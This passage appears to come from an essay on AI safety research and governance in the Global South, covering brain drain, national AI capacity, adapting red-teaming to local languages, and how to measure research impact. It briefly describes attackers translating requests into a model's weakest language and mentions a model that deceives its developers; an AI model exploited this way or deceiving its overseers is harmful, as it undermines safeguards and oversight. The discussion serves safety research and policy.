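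Before the Geneva meeting, the African digital policy organisation CIPESA (2026) published a joint statement by two civil society coalitions. The coalitions argued that the current path of AI had strengthened "the neocolonial structures of development", and asked for rules based on human rights and equity. People from the Global South were trying to shape the rules, but these groups mainly wanted to change who holds power over AI.

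The Global South is also unlikely to negotiate as a single bloc. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) argue that these countries have very different capabilities and that most have little power to set the agenda. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* concludes that the rules for advanced AI are developing with little African input. A few larger countries might do better together. If the BRICS countries adopt South Africa's proposal for independent scientific evaluation of AI, that would be much stronger evidence for the fourth claim than any so far.

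### Join, build or adapt

The four claims are mostly about governments. A researcher in São Paulo or Nairobi faces a different choice, and the 2026 map of Latin American work describes three possible strategies.

#### Join institutions in the hubs

Researchers who move to a hub can work with experienced colleagues, and sometimes with models that outsiders can't test. They may also be present when a company or government makes a decision. Araújo, the Brazilian organiser, made this move and now works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Researchers from Argentina and Peru have joined organisations in Britain.

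The main drawback is the loss of senior people. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers move abroad. The estimate covers AI research in general, not just safety or the Global South. They argue that emigration makes it harder for the countries researchers leave to develop AI expertise, and that local employers can't match the salaries and resources offered elsewhere.

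Suppose a researcher in Buenos Aires is deciding whether to move to London. She would get twice as much done each year in London, but if she stayed she would train one new researcher every two years. Her yearly output in Buenos Aires is one unit, and each person she trains then produces one unit a year.

After six years in London, she would have produced 12 units. In Buenos Aires, she would have produced six and her two recruits four and two, for the same total. Over a longer period, staying in Buenos Aires would produce more. But if half of her recruits' work would have happened without her, the six-year total for Buenos Aires would be nine. The example also treats all research as equally useful, although work done close to a company's safety team may have more effect.

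#### Build separate capacity

The argument for separate capacity is that a country can't shape a technology it doesn't have. Its own models, computers and institutions would give it experience, and some protection if foreign companies or donors withdrew. The American chip rule strengthens this argument, because it changed the prospects for data centres in five countries within days.

But a country can spend heavily on separate AI capacity and still depend on foreign suppliers. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that Malaysia was considering Chinese chips for a $494 million national AI project. That would replace some dependence on the United States with dependence on China. The project's budget is close to the roughly $554 million that the main AI safety funders gave worldwide in 2025. A national model also doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. LatamGPT,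 for example, was released without published safety tests.

A safety laboratory would be far cheaper. At the $3,000 a month that BAISH proposes for senior staff in Buenos Aires, ten researchers would cost $360,000 a year excluding computing, less than a thousandth of the Malaysian budget. Finding ten people with enough experience would be harder than paying them, especially if the best candidates have already moved abroad.

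#### Adapt methods and send the results back

The map favours a third strategy, which it calls *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. Brazilian modernists used the word in the 1920s for absorbing foreign ideas and making them their own. In AI safety, this means adapting methods from the hubs to local problems and producing results that the hubs can use.

The map's main example is MiJaBench, which applies red-teaming to Portuguese. Red-teaming is already common in the hubs. The results could matter outside Brazil because an attacker in London can translate a request into whichever language a model handles worst.

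The same reasoning applies to biological data. According to the map, poorly protected health and biological databases in Latin America could be easy targets for AI-assisted hackers, which could make it easier to create a dangerous pathogen. Securing a database in Lima could therefore help protect people outside Peru from a pandemic.

This strategy fails if nobody in the hubs uses the results. Finding more safety gaps between languages may also become less useful, because the best commercial models now have only small gaps between English and several African languages. If a model has learned to deceive its developers, testing it in more languages is unlikely to solve the underlying problem.

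### Are the best opportunities elsewhere?

Some readers of the map were sceptical. A Brazilian who had worked on AI's effects for about three years found Brazil's debate on AI unfocused, with regulation, misinformation and national strategy mixed together, and blamed a lack of clarity about what the Brazilian state wanted from AI. Someone who had looked at career options in Chile agreed, and added that people there strongly preferred local projects but generally had no strong case for the projects' impact. This person thought most of the best opportunities were in the United States, China, Britain and the EU.

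That seems right for work that aims to influence the companies training the most advanced models. A Chilean law on deepfakes could protect many people, but it is hard to see how it would stop a company in California from losing control of a model. Anyone who justifies a local project by its effect on catastrophic risk should be able to name the decision it might change and who makes it.

Far fewer people work on AI policy in smaller countries, so one well-argued submission may change how a ministry sees the risks. This matters most where the ministry controls something important, such as data centres or a vote in an international negotiation.

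Second, people can choose what to work on regardless of where they live. The debate experiments in Buenos Aires could have been run in London, and remote programmes let someone in Santiago work with a mentor in Berkeley. This matters a lot to people who can't get a visa or have to look after relatives. Instead of joining a weak local project, they may be able to work remotely on a problem that researchers in the hubs care about.

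A researcher working remotely from Santiago can analyse an open-weight model or write about American policy, but is unlikely to see a company's unreleased models or meet its staff by chance. If the hubs are valuable because they offer these things, remote work provides only part of the benefit.

### Three ways to do harm or waste effort

Araújo's 2023 essay was about organisers rather than researchers, but he also doubted whether more activity was always good. He gave three main warnings.

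**Poor early work can discredit the field.** An official who meets an unprepared AI safety group may decide to listen to someone else, and by 2023 many other interest groups wanted to talk about AI. Araújo therefore advised newcomers to start with small educational projects, get feedback early, and approach senior officials only after building a record of good work.

This effect would be hard to prove, because officials rarely explain why they stopped answering emails. Interviews with officials and professors could at least show whether a bad first meeting had put them off. impactRIO's trouble with its university is one example of damaged relations, though its director blamed poor communication rather than poor research.

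**Recruits may end up advancing AI capabilities.** Araújo had met people from poorer countries who found the safety arguments convincing, went abroad for fellowships and eventually took jobs making AI more powerful, though he had only a few anecdotes. One reader replied that it was already too late to worry much about this. Araújo agreed that it mattered less than before but still thought it worth some care.

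Programmes could follow their alumni for several years and record which teams they join. Some of their work would be difficult to classify as safety research or not, since a method for understanding a model can also help to improve it. A few extra engineers probably make little difference to companies that already employ thousands, but losing them could matter much more to a safety group with five members.

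**The most able people might have entered the field anyway.** This is the easiest of the three to test, by comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. But the result would be less reliable for the most able, who are the people Araújo had in mind.

Araújo also listed ways he could be wrong. Moving slowly might waste a period of unusual public interest in AI and let less careful groups set the terms of the debate. Or recruiting people into AI safety might do more harm than good everywhere, in which case a more careful approach wouldn't be enough.

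### Has this research changed what anyone does?

Researchers can check whether a project had intermediate effects, such as changing a company's safeguards or an institute's tests, but they can't directly measure how much it reduced the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

The closest case is AI Safety South Africa's work for the UK AI Security Institute. The institute paid the Cape Town group for several tasks and then gave it a research grant, so it presumably found the earlier work useful. But it isn't publicly known whether any of the group's results changed how the institute tests models.

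The New Delhi commitments are an example of political influence, though no company appears to have reported on its progress with language testing. Kenya's participation in the Singapore-led joint language tests may be another, because the Frontier Model Forum brought the tests to the industry's attention. But the forum's advice is voluntary, and Kenya was only one participant.

Other researchers use ILINA's work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites two of its essays, one on how the Global South could use the EU's code of practice for AI and one on the risks of automating work too quickly. Citations suggest that people find the research useful, but they don't show that a government has acted on it.

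No public example seems to go further than these, and no leading company appears to have said that it changed a safeguard against catastrophic misuse or loss of control because of research from the Global South. This is only weak evidence that the research has had no effect, because companies seldom say which outside study led to a change and much of the work is only a year or two old.

Researchers could test for themselves whether their reports lead developers to fix weaknesses. A team that finds 20 similar weaknesses in a model could pick ten at random to report to the developer and publish, keep the other ten private, and then test the next version. If the developer has fixed eight of the reported weaknesses and two of the others, the report probably made a difference. If it has fixed eight of each, general improvements are a better explanation.

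The team would have to choose weaknesses that it could safely keep private for a few months, which rules out anything that might help someone build a weapon. It would also need to test both versions the same way. The work would mostly involve asking a commercial model questions, so it would cost little, and a group in Goiás or Nairobi could do it without moving to a hub.
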